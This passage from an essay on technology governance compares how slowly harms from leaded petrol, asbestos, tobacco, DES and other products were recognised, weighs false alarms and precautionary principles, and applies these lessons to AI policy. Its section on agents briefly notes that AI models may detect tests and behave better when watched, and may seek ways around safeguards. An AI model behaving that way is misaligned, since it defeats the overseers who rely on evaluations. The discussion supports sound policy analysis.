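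Long latency also means much of the harm is already unavoidable when the first cases appear. Suppose a product gives 1,000 people a year an exposure that will eventually kill them, and the government bans the product on the day the first victim falls ill. Fewer than 700 people have had a fatal exposure by then if the latency is eight months, compared with 40,000 if it is 40 years. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes such cases as "pipelines" of consequences that nobody can stop.

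Much asbestos exposure came after the warnings. By 1964, most experts had accepted that asbestos was linked to mesothelioma, but a London surgeon who died of the disease at 47 had breathed dust from damaged pipes under Middlesex Hospital between 1966 and 1973. Britain introduced licensing and stricter exposure limits in 1984 and banned asbestos completely in 1999. A study for Greenpeace, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected by 2030.

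### Thalidomide and DES

The drugs thalidomide and DES both harmed children whose mothers took them during pregnancy. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Thousands of babies were born with missing or severely shortened limbs. This defect is otherwise very rare and was obvious at birth, only months after the mother had taken the drug. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the defect to thalidomide in 1961, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug that November.

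DES, or diethylstilbestrol, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. Doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages, and the babies generally looked healthy. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported a rare vaginal cancer in a small group of young women, most of whose mothers had taken DES while pregnant. Later that year, American regulators advised against using it in pregnancy.

Thalidomide's harm was discovered in four years and that of DES in more than twenty, largely because the cancer DES caused took longer to appear. But thalidomide also damaged a large share of the babies whose mothers took it during the critical weeks of pregnancy, while the cancer affected only about one in 1,000 daughters of women who took DES. A safety test that examined newborns for deformities could have caught thalidomide's harm but not this cancer.

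Doctors could have stopped prescribing DES to prevent miscarriages before anyone knew it caused cancer. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, data from trials in 1953 showed that DES did not prevent miscarriages in certain groups of women and was harmful. Doctors seem not to have appreciated this at the time, companies kept marketing the drug, and countries did not ban its use in pregnancy for another 20 to 30 years. If a product has little benefit, even a vague worry about harm is a good reason to stop using it. That argument would count against a useless AI tool, but much less against one that helps people.

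### Tobacco

Cigarettes caused no early harm as visible as the factory deaths or the X-ray burns. Machines made mass production possible in the 1880s, and sales rose sharply in the early twentieth century, but lung cancer usually appears only after decades of smoking. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* (2013) dates the discovery of the link to 1951, although important studies appeared in 1950.

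After that, the main obstacle was resistance from the producers. The industry mobilised in the 1950s to cast doubt on the evidence, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*. It funded its own research body, whose scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, said that everyone on his advisory board had an open mind. The companies only had to make the question seem open, not show that smoking was safe, because a government that insisted on proof would go on waiting. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and warning labels appeared on American cigarette packets in 1966.

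Historians who testified for the tobacco industry in later lawsuits claimed that everybody had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. They also claimed that nobody had proved it until 1964 or even later, so there had been good reason for doubt. The second claim shows a weakness of reactive governance that exists however quickly a harm appears. If rules must wait for proof, anyone who profits from a harmful product has a reason to prolong the argument.

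### The lags

The table shows the time from the start of wide use to a credible warning of the harm, and from that warning to action by a government or company.

| Technology and harm | First wide use | First visible harm | First credible warning | First measure against the harm | Use to warning (years) | Warning to measure (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, low-level poisoning | 1923 | 1924 | 1922 | 1973 (US) | −1 | 51 |
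| X-rays and radium, cancer | 1896 | 1896 | 1929 | 1961 (UK) | 33 | 32 |
| Asbestos, mesothelioma | 1879 | 1898 | 1960 | 1984 (UK) | 81 | 24 |
| Thalidomide, birth defects | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 | 1961 (West Germany) | 4 | Under 1 |
| DES, cancer in daughters | 1947 | None | 1971 | 1971 (US) | 24 | Under 1 |
| Tobacco, lung cancer | About 1910 | None | 1951 | 1966 (US) | About 41 | 15 |

Several of these dates are debatable. For asbestos, 1879 is when mining began in Canada, and wide use came somewhat later. Counting lung cancer instead of mesothelioma would date the warning to 1938, when the German authorities accepted that asbestos caused it, and make the second lag 46 years. Radiologists had died of suspected radiation cancers before 1929. The American warning labels did not restrict smoking, so 15 years is a low estimate of the lag for tobacco. Dates also differ between countries. According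 to the Oxford Lead Symposium, Japan regulated leaded petrol before the United States did, and Britain acted later than both.

Even a visible harm did not always bring a quick response. New York banned leaded petrol within weeks of the factory deaths, but 33 years passed between Deane's report on asbestos and the first dust rules.

### Whether the visible harm hid the slow one

In six of the fourteen case studies in its first volume, the European Environment Agency found that obvious short-term effects came before less obvious long-term ones, sometimes by many decades. It warned against treating this as a rule. Some chronic harms, such as damage to the ozone layer, appeared without any earlier acute harm to people.

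The agency also found that attention to immediate harms could delay work on slower ones. Doctors concerned with immediate injuries strongly influenced the early standards for asbestos and radiation, while research on long-term effects remained relatively neglected. Leaded petrol fits the same pattern. After the factory deaths, Hayhurst and Kehoe looked for severe poisoning in the general public but found none. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia University, had objected at the 1925 meeting that counting deaths would overlook survivors' disabilities.

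Fixing a visible harm can make a hidden one worse. In the 1950s, Europeans dealt with deadly urban smog partly by building taller chimneys. City air improved, but the sulphur travelled further and fell as acid rain on distant lakes and forests. The agency suggests that the success in the cities may have drawn attention away from the damage elsewhere.

But visible harm also helped. Without the deaths in New Jersey, Henderson might have had no national meeting at which to give his warning. Some remedies also work against both kinds of harm. Gee and Greenberg point out that better ventilation in asbestos factories before 1930 would have reduced exposure, and with it both asbestosis and the cancers that nobody yet knew about.

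A remedy's effect on slower harms therefore depends on whether it reduces exposure to the cause or only removes the visible symptom. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to stop giving dangerous advice to people in distress. That prevents a serious harm and the newspaper stories about it, but people may depend on the chatbot as much as before, or trust it more. A limit on daily use might reduce both problems, though it would also inconvenience people who have neither. The priority objection is that present harms should come first, but work on them will also help with slower harms if the two share a cause and the remedy acts on it.

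### Lack of knowledge and failure to act

The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* (2001) separates harms that nobody could have foreseen from cases in which people clearly ignored warnings. The cancer caused by DES belongs to the first group until 1971, while asbestos after 1960 and tobacco after 1951 belong to the second.

In the cases in between, people suspected a harm and could have investigated it but did not. The US Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies of leaded petrol that its own committee had recommended. The British government could have followed the health of asbestos workers from 1898, using methods available at the time. The agency also cites Britain's later epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, during which the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence of harm, although nobody was looking for such evidence.

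The European Environment Agency suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. Leaded petrol fits this view, since the warning came before the first sale. The other cases in the table fit less well if we only count years, because more time passed before the warning than between the warning and a measure, though for radiation the difference was small. But use often grew after the warning, so a short period of inaction could do more damage than a longer period of ignorance. Imports of asbestos into what is now the EU, for example, peaked in the mid-1970s, some fifteen years after the South African study.

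The two problems also need different remedies. Long-term monitoring might have revealed the cancers caused by asbestos sooner, but it would have done little about tobacco after 1951, when researchers already had the evidence. Agreeing in advance on how much evidence would be enough to act might have helped with tobacco.

### The same test for AI

ChatGPT has been available to the public for almost four years. If someone had reviewed each of the older technologies after four years of wide use, only thalidomide would have failed. By 1927 leaded petrol had killed factory workers, but a committee of experts had just found no good grounds for banning it. By 1900 X-rays had caused burns but no known cancers. There was no sign yet of mesothelioma in 1883, of cancer in the daughters of DES users in 1951, or of an epidemic of lung cancer in 1914.

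Visible acute harm is therefore no evidence that delayed harm is absent, and neither is a few years without serious trouble. We can learn a good deal from four years of experience with chatbots about harms that take months to appear, but almost nothing about harms that take twenty years. This removes one reason for believing T2, but it does not show that AI has delayed harms, because plenty of technologies may have done visible damage and no delayed damage.

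A defender of the timing objection can reply that these were toxic substances, which harm the body through mechanisms known to be slow, such as cancer. AI systems have no direct equivalent, which is a fair reason not to apply mesothelioma's 40-year latency to AI. The claim that AI does slow harm needs its own mechanism, such as doctors who never learn to work unaided or governments that stop depending on their citizens, and evidence that the mechanism operates.

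The defender can also point out that health statistics and research methods are much better than they were in 1925. Better data would probably have exposed the effects of lead sooner. But in 1951 even perfect records could not have revealed the cancers that DES would cause, because the oldest of the daughters were still small children.

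## Past cases where reaction worked, early action worked or the alarm was false

Historians chose to study asbestos, lead and tobacco because the products had proved harmful, so these histories are weaker evidence for early action than they seem. The European Environment Agency selected the fourteen cases in its 2001 volume from "well-known hazards" about which "sufficient is now known" to judge how governments had dealt with them. The agency calls all fourteen false negatives, meaning that governments and others at first regarded the activity as harmless and evidence of harm emerged later.

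Suppose scientists warn about 100 new products, 14 of which are dangerous, and governments ignore every warning. Someone who studies only the 14 dangerous products will find only correct warnings, and will miss that heeding all the warnings would have meant restricting 86 harmless products too. Restricting all 100 might still have been worthwhile if the 14 did enough damage, but judging that requires studying the harmless products as well.

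The agency knew about this gap. It invited industry representatives to submit cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, and some people recommended an American publication with about 25 examples. When the agency asked for the strongest half-dozen, nobody supplied them. Another candidate was the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on the day, either because people had exaggerated the danger or because programmers had fixed the software in time. Successful prevention can look like a false alarm afterwards, so a fair sample of either is hard to assemble.

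### Plane crashes, seat belts and cholera

Aviation is probably the best example in favor of reacting to harms rather than anticipating them. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. Airlines stopped flying Comets, resumed in March, and lost another in April. British investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue. Designers built later airliners to withstand such fatigue.

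Each Comet crash was obvious, left wreckage that held clues to the cause, and killed a limited number of people. Airlines could also ground every Comet within a day. Even so, the second crash happened because flights had resumed before anyone knew what had caused the first. Aviation also doesn't rely on reaction alone, since regulators must approve a new design before it may carry passengers. A break-in by an AI agent might leave similar evidence and allow a similar response, but a gradual loss of professional skill would not leave such evidence.

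Road deaths were just as visible, but car safety improved much more slowly. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the US government didn't require belts in all new cars until 1968, after nearly a decade of debate and opposition from carmakers. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans in a Washington Post poll opposed mandatory seat belt laws. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, give these dates and cite an official estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Many people probably died because of the delay, but we can't calculate how many by multiplying that figure by nine, because many people do not wear a belt just because the car has one.

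One likely reason for the difference is that a plane crash kills many people at once and leads to an inquiry into the aircraft. Road deaths happen in ones and twos, and people usually blame a driver. Each death was visible, but somebody had to add them up and connect them to the design of the car. Institutions are less likely to respond in time (T3) to AI harms that are scattered in the same way, such as wrong medical advice that hurts one user at a time.

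Authorities can react very quickly when the remedy is simple. Cholera killed about 500 people in one London parish in ten days in 1854. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of the first 83 victims around Golden Square had drunk from the Broad Street pump. On 7 September he recommended removing its handle, and the authorities did so the next day. Most experts still thought cholera spread through the air, and Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium only 30 years later.

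The European Environment Agency describes this as precaution, because Snow could not prove the cause. It was also a reaction, since hundreds of people had already died and the outbreak was declining. The consequences of a mistake matter more than the label. If Snow had been wrong, people would have had to fetch their water elsewhere for a while.

### Action before the damage appeared

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Chemists predicted that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1977 the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, several years before most of Europe took similar steps and before anyone had observed the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. After the British scientist Joe Farman discovered the hole, governments agreed on international limits in the Montreal Protocol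 of 1987.

Governments acted in two stages. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans rested on a prediction, but manufacturers could replace the CFCs fairly easily, so a mistaken ban would have done little harm. The worldwide limits were more demanding, and governments adopted them when they had much better evidence. In slides from 2013, the Collaborative on Health and the Environment cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Nobody can check these figures by counting patients, because they depend on how many cases would have occurred without the limits.

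The ozone case is good evidence that some measures must come before proof (E4). But chemists could test the suspected reactions in a laboratory, and everyone knew which substances to restrict. People who fear that governments will stop depending on their citizens cannot run a comparable experiment, and they disagree about what to restrict.

A precaution can also prevent a harm that nobody foresaw. In the early 1970s the United States banned the use of meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease, in human food and animal feed. The European Environment Agency thinks this may have helped the country avoid a BSE epidemic like Britain's. Nobody can be sure, because other differences between the two countries may explain why the United States avoided one.

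The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves is less clear. In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues worried that such experiments might accidentally give bacteria genes for cancer or for resistance to antibiotics, and published a letter asking for a voluntary halt to some of them. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and proposed rules on which laboratories could do which experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted most of the rules in June 1976 for the research it funded, and relaxed them later as scientists gained experience with the technique.

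Local officials and residents helped scientists settle the matter, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines. A board of local people then met twice a week throughout the autumn. In February 1977 the city passed its own rules, which were stricter than the federal ones and required regular inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

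Asilomar may have prevented an accident, or the danger may have been small from the start. Either way, the field flourished under the rules, and regulators could loosen them. Both facts support reversible early action. The precedent is weaker for AI companies, which do not depend on a public funder that can set conditions and compete for far more money than university biologists did in 1975.

Early action can also be slow. Even with leading scientists asking for rules, the NIH guidelines came 16 months after the Asilomar meeting. The delay did little harm because scientists put off most of the experiments in question until the rules were ready. AI companies would be unlikely to hold back a new model for that long.

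### False alarms

In its 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency tried to fill the gap it had acknowledged in 2001. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases, all American, met this definition.

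| Alarm | What the authorities did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Food irradiation, from 1968 | Withdrew a permit and held back new ones until the 1980s | Reviews found irradiated food safe to eat |
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant more corn | The blight returned but did far less damage than expected |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Vaccinated 40 million people | The epidemic never came |
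| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a cancer warning on the label | It causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people |

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. These include acid rain, which critics had dismissed but which damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States. In roughly another third, scientists still disagreed or lacked evidence. Most of the remaining cases did not meet the definition of a regulatory false alarm for other reasons. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, for example, led some parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count because regulators never acted on it.

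Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But their count of four false alarms in 88 cases does not measure how often precaution goes wrong. To find that out, someone would have to take a fair sample of precautionary rules, including those nobody complained about, and check whether each suspected risk was real.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the undecided cases. About 29 of the 88 cases were real risks and four were false alarms, so false alarms made up 12% of the cases that researchers could decide. If all of the roughly 29 undecided cases eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the share would rise to 33 out of 62, or slightly more than half. Showing that something is harmless is also much harder than leaving the question open. According to Hansen and Tickner, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put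 only one substance in its category for substances that probably do not cause cancer in people.

The review first appeared as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to how that version sorted its cases. He argued that it labelled highly uncertain risks as real, treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. Cox's criticism makes the count of four less trustworthy, but it does not establish a better one.

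The swine flu case was the most damaging of the four. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. New strains had always led to major epidemics before, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

By December, doctors had noticed that some vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme and later paid $83 million in compensation.

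Hansen and Tickner think the original decision was defensible, and they have a point. Pandemics had killed about 70,000 people in 1957 and 33,000 in 1968, and nobody could know that this one would not arrive. Like fire insurance, a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

Officials had less excuse for preparing so little for the possibility that they were wrong. A small study of volunteers and another of monkeys suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others feared that too many people would die while the government distributed it. Storing the vaccine would have shortened the delay in responding to an epidemic, though perhaps not by enough, without exposing anyone to side effects in the meantime.

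### When caution itself does harm

Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that this cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Using hourly records from power plants, they found that mainly coal plants and imported electricity had replaced the reactors. They conclude that a policymaker would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the shutdown worthwhile.

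The cost estimate applies to a country that burned more coal when it gave up nuclear power. A country with plenty of spare wind or hydroelectric power might have paid much less. The estimate also depends on the monetary value assigned to each death.

Japan's own response also did harm. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi cite estimates that radiation from the accident would eventually kill about 130 people and that the evacuation killed 1,232. Comparing the two figures overstates the case against evacuating, since more people might have died of radiation if they had stayed. The paper also examines deaths linked to higher electricity prices after Japan stopped producing nuclear power. If the whole country was affected as much as the places studied, those deaths probably outnumbered the deaths from the accident within four years.

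In both countries, people feared a conspicuous disaster, and avoiding it caused diffuse harm. A person dying of lung disease in a German city can't know whether a closed reactor contributed. Hansen and Tickner did not count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because the American halt in building reactors was never official policy and partly because reactors are expensive and produce radioactive waste. Those reasons are fair under their definition, but leaving such cases out understates the harm caution can do.

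Any account of slow and hidden harms should include those that early action might cause. Suppose a government banned AI from colonoscopies in case doctors lost their skills. Doctors would probably miss some growths that the software would have marked, and some patients would develop preventable cancers without knowing that the ban was responsible. A rule requiring hospitals to test doctors occasionally without AI would avoid most of that harm.

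### Social media

Social media may turn out to be a case of late reaction or a false alarm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt believes that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that most studies find only a correlation, often a weak one, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online.

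Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from having accounts on the main platforms, although Haidt and Odgers still disagree. If Haidt is right, the ban came more than a decade after the harm began, while if Odgers is right, it cuts teenagers off from their friends for little benefit. In the United States, families and state governments have sued Meta and other companies. A verdict against a company decides only what it owes to particular plaintiffs and doesn't establish how social media affects teenagers on average.

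Scientists still disagree about the main alleged harm of social media, even though billions of people have used it, many researchers have studied it, and the companies hold detailed records of what their users do. This gives reason to doubt that evidence about chatbots will settle matters quickly. Scientists have had far less time to study AI companions, and the product changes more from year to year.

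### The California report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also commissioned a group of scholars to advise him, and Bommasani and colleagues published their advice in June 2025. The veto had left open what counts as evidence, and they argue that it includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They draw their main historical lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy.

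The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers were already describing its security problems in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. As the network became commercial, too many people depended on the old design for it to be replaced. Bommasani and his co-authors conclude that developers should build in safety before a design becomes too entrenched to change.

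The lesson is plausible, but the cost of ignoring it is unclear. The paper says the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but it also puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. It also acknowledges that the early design made an open worldwide network possible. A more secure internet might have grown more slowly, and nobody has measured what that slower growth would have cost.

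They draw the lesson from tobacco that governments should make companies disclose what they know about their products' risks, and have outsiders check it. The cigarette companies' own research had confirmed the harm that they disputed in public. Lawsuits eventually revealed this and led to a 1998 settlement that required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. This reactive governance came decades too late for many smokers.

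The oil companies also knew more than they admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide from burning fuel could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Scientists at ExxonMobil later predicted global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the warming was. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that simulations can provide evidence before a harm occurs, and that independent experts should assess the risks so that companies do not control what the public learns.

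The second lesson applies well to AI, because AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. The first applies to some risks better than others. Climate models rest on well-tested physics, and laboratories can likewise test whether an AI model can break into a computer network. There is no equally reliable way to simulate how a country would change if most of its people were no longer needed at work.

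Bommasani and his co-authors deliberately chose moments when better rules could have made a difference. This is a sensible way to look for lessons, but it leads to the same bias as in the European Environment Agency's collections. They add three short examples of successful regulation (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) but include no false alarms. They also warn that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

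The recommendations are mostly still justified despite this criticism because they are modest. Companies should publish more about their safety practices, outsiders should be able to test models without fear of legal action, the law should protect whistleblowers, and someone should collect reports of harm after a model's release. If the alarm about AI proved false, these measures would have wasted some time and money, but much of the information would still be useful. The three histories would support a ban much less strongly.

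### Is AI like a toxic substance?

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (Bogen, 2026) compares AI to PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed that small doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Bogen also cites Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, who likens AI to asbestos because it is extremely useful, hidden in all sorts of places and very hard to remove if it turns out to be harmful.

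These comparisons describe how a slow harm from AI could go unnoticed, but they aren't evidence that one exists. Bogen's history of regulation is more useful. Until the late 1960s, American regulators dealt mostly with acute poisoning, which appears within days or weeks. Then better instruments began to detect previously undetectable traces of chemicals, and studies suggested that low doses might cause cancer. Different agencies drew very different conclusions from the same studies because they made different assumptions about how harm falls as the dose falls.

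In 1983 a US National Research Council report recommended that scientists first estimate how large a risk is and how sure they are, and that policymakers then decide separately whether to accept it. Bogen thinks AI companies often mix the two judgments. When a developer announces that a model is safe enough to release, it may be unclear how much the claim rests on test results and how much on a decision to accept the remaining danger. Separating the two judgments would make clearer which disagreements more evidence could resolve, though it would not settle the argument about early action.

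She admits that the analogy has limits. A toxicologist can measure a dose in milligrams and expect the substance to behave the same way next year, but nobody can measure exposure to AI like that, because developers keep releasing new models and a small change can make one much safer or more dangerous. How much this undermines a long study depends on what causes the harm. If the harm comes from one model's bad advice, a study may be obsolete before it is published. If doctors lose skill because they leave the searching to software, the next version will probably have the same effect, so the findings will still be useful.

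AI is also easier to withdraw than asbestos, which stays in the walls after a ban. A company can correct or switch off a chatbot on its own servers within a day, for every user at once. This is a good reason to expect reaction to work better for many AI harms than it did for asbestos. But developers cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and correcting or switching off a chatbot does not restore skills that people have lost.

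Bogen's other reservation is about free expression. Many AI systems produce text and images, so restricting their use, unlike restricting industrial chemicals, can limit what people may say or read. This problem is serious for a rule about which opinions a chatbot may express, but much smaller for a rule requiring a company to test whether its product makes users dependent, or to report when an agent breaks into someone else's computer.

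The comparison with chemicals such as asbestos fails most clearly for AI agents. Bommasani and colleagues note that some AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. Such a model could behave better during a test than in normal use. An agent can also look for a way around a safeguard, which no chemical does. The program that Morris released in 1988 is a closer precedent. It spread further than he intended, and he could not stop it once he realised what was happening. It could not plan, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for months.

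## When it pays to act before harm is proven

Governments waited too long on asbestos, and in 1976 the United States vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A government facing a new technology cannot tell from these examples whether it is about to act too late or unnecessarily. It has to weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what burdens a measure would impose, and how much anyone would learn by waiting. E4, the premise that some measures must come before proof, and T4, the claim that early action is unnecessary, are both claims about the result of weighing these factors.

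### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers and diplomats have tried to write general rules for when to act before harm is proven. The best known is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing "cost-effective measures".

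This is a weak precautionary principle. It covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures. It removes one excuse for delay, but a government may still decline to act because the threat is too remote. The declaration concerns the environment, but a similar rule for AI would support cheap measures such as occasionally testing how doctors perform without AI. It would not support a halt to training new models unless somebody first showed that a halt was cost-effective. Principle 17 adds a duty to look for harm by requiring an impact assessment before an authority decides on an activity that is likely to damage the environment significantly.

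Strong versions of the precautionary principle go much further. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature says that activities should not proceed when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong version both reverses that burden and drops the limit to serious or irreversible damage. The open letter of March 2023 came close to the strong version when its signatories asked for protocols that would make advanced AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

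In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it offers no guidance. He accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, just as people sensibly buy smoke alarms. But he argues that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids every option. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to license an AI system that answers medical questions at night. Some patients may follow bad advice from it, but without it others may get no advice until morning. The rule would forbid the ministry from licensing the system, refusing to license it, or licensing it in only part of the country.

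Sunstein argues that people think the strong principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind. Air travel, for example, causes more public concern than heat waves. But this last bias hardly favours waiting for harm to appear, because people may well neglect a harm that, like a heat wave, builds up slowly and has no memorable victims.

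In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that shifting the burden of proof to firms neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. He thinks it makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. Whether this works depends on what firms have to prove. A developer could show that patients who used its system for a year did better than those who did not, but it could not show that a new system will do no harm over twenty years. Requiring such proof would amount to a ban. The burden of proof matters especially for slow harms because neither side can prove its case for years, and whoever bears the burden will lose until then.

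### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against acting on predictions in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He argued that people learn what is dangerous mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If every trial needs a guarantee against error, this learning stops, and society loses unforeseeable benefits, including some that would have made people safer. Because predictions of harm are so often wrong, he preferred to spend money on a general ability to cope with surprises, and to prepare for a specific danger only when it was likely and well understood.

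Trial and error requires people to notice the error and survive it. If a company changes its chatbot and gets 1,000 complaints in a week, it can change the chatbot back. If schools let pupils use AI for all their writing, nobody may discover what the pupils failed to learn until they are adults, and by then several more year groups will have had the same education. Wildavsky's defenders could answer that schools should therefore test pupils' unaided writing every year, so that the trial can continue but mistakes are found sooner. This is a good answer, but it requires somebody to set up the tests before anyone has proved a harm.

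David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes the same dilemma for governments, which may lock in poorly designed rules if they act too early and may no longer be able to do much if they act too late. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, whatever one expects AI to do.

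Collingridge's dilemma is a warning against waiting for complete knowledge, but also against making confident rules early, when people know the least about a technology's effects. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can easily correct or abandon. A hospital that adopts AI could follow this advice by keeping some doctors practised in working without it. That would slow the growth of dependence on AI even before anyone knew whether the dependence was harmful.

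### Keeping options open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave economic reasons for being careful with irreversible decisions. Suppose a school authority is considering replacing its human tutors with an AI tutor. Over ten years, the AI is equally likely to bring a gain of 1 a year by teaching better or a loss of 0.8 a year by teaching worse. Once the human tutors have left, the authority cannot get them back. The expected value of switching now is half of 10 minus half of 8, or 1. Because this is positive, the authority might go ahead.

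But suppose a neighbouring authority already uses the same AI tutor and will know within a year how well it teaches. If the first authority waits, it has an even chance of nine good years and no chance of any bad ones, which is worth 4.5. That is 3.5 more than adopting the tutor now, and the difference is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. These figures are simple averages, so the authority need not dislike risk to prefer waiting.

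The result depends on two assumptions. If the authority could rehire its tutors after one bad year, switching immediately would be worth half of 10 minus half of 0.8, or 4.6, which is slightly better than waiting. If no neighbour were using the AI tutor, the authority would learn nothing from a year's delay, and switching a year late would be worth only 0.9. Option value is therefore a reason to delay only when the decision is hard to reverse and useful information will arrive in the meantime.

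The prospect of learning more can also favour less caution. Suppose a hospital group could spend 10 units on a programme to preserve its doctors' unaided skills. There is a 30% chance that AI is eroding those skills, which would eventually cost 50. If the group could never find out whether this was happening, the programme would be worthwhile, because it costs less than the average loss of 15. Now suppose a study will settle the question within a year, and the programme could still prevent all but 5 of the loss if it started then. By waiting, the group faces a 30% chance of losing 15 (5 from erosion and 10 for the programme), or 4.5 on average. Acting now would cost 10, and if the alarm proved false, that money could be as irrecoverable as lost skills.

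Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich analysed this conflict more generally in 2000. In their model, people can consume more today by adding to a stock of something that may later prove harmful, such as a pollutant. If scientists will know more tomorrow, people have a reason to keep the stock low and preserve their choices, but they also have less need to hold back now because they will be able to respond more precisely. Better future science justifies more restraint today only if people's prudence (how much extra they save when the future becomes riskier) is more than twice their aversion to risk, as economists measure the two. Nobody can derive an AI policy from that condition, but it shows that expecting to know more later does not automatically favour either acting now or waiting.

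### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have applied these ideas to AI and reached opposite recommendations, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harm.

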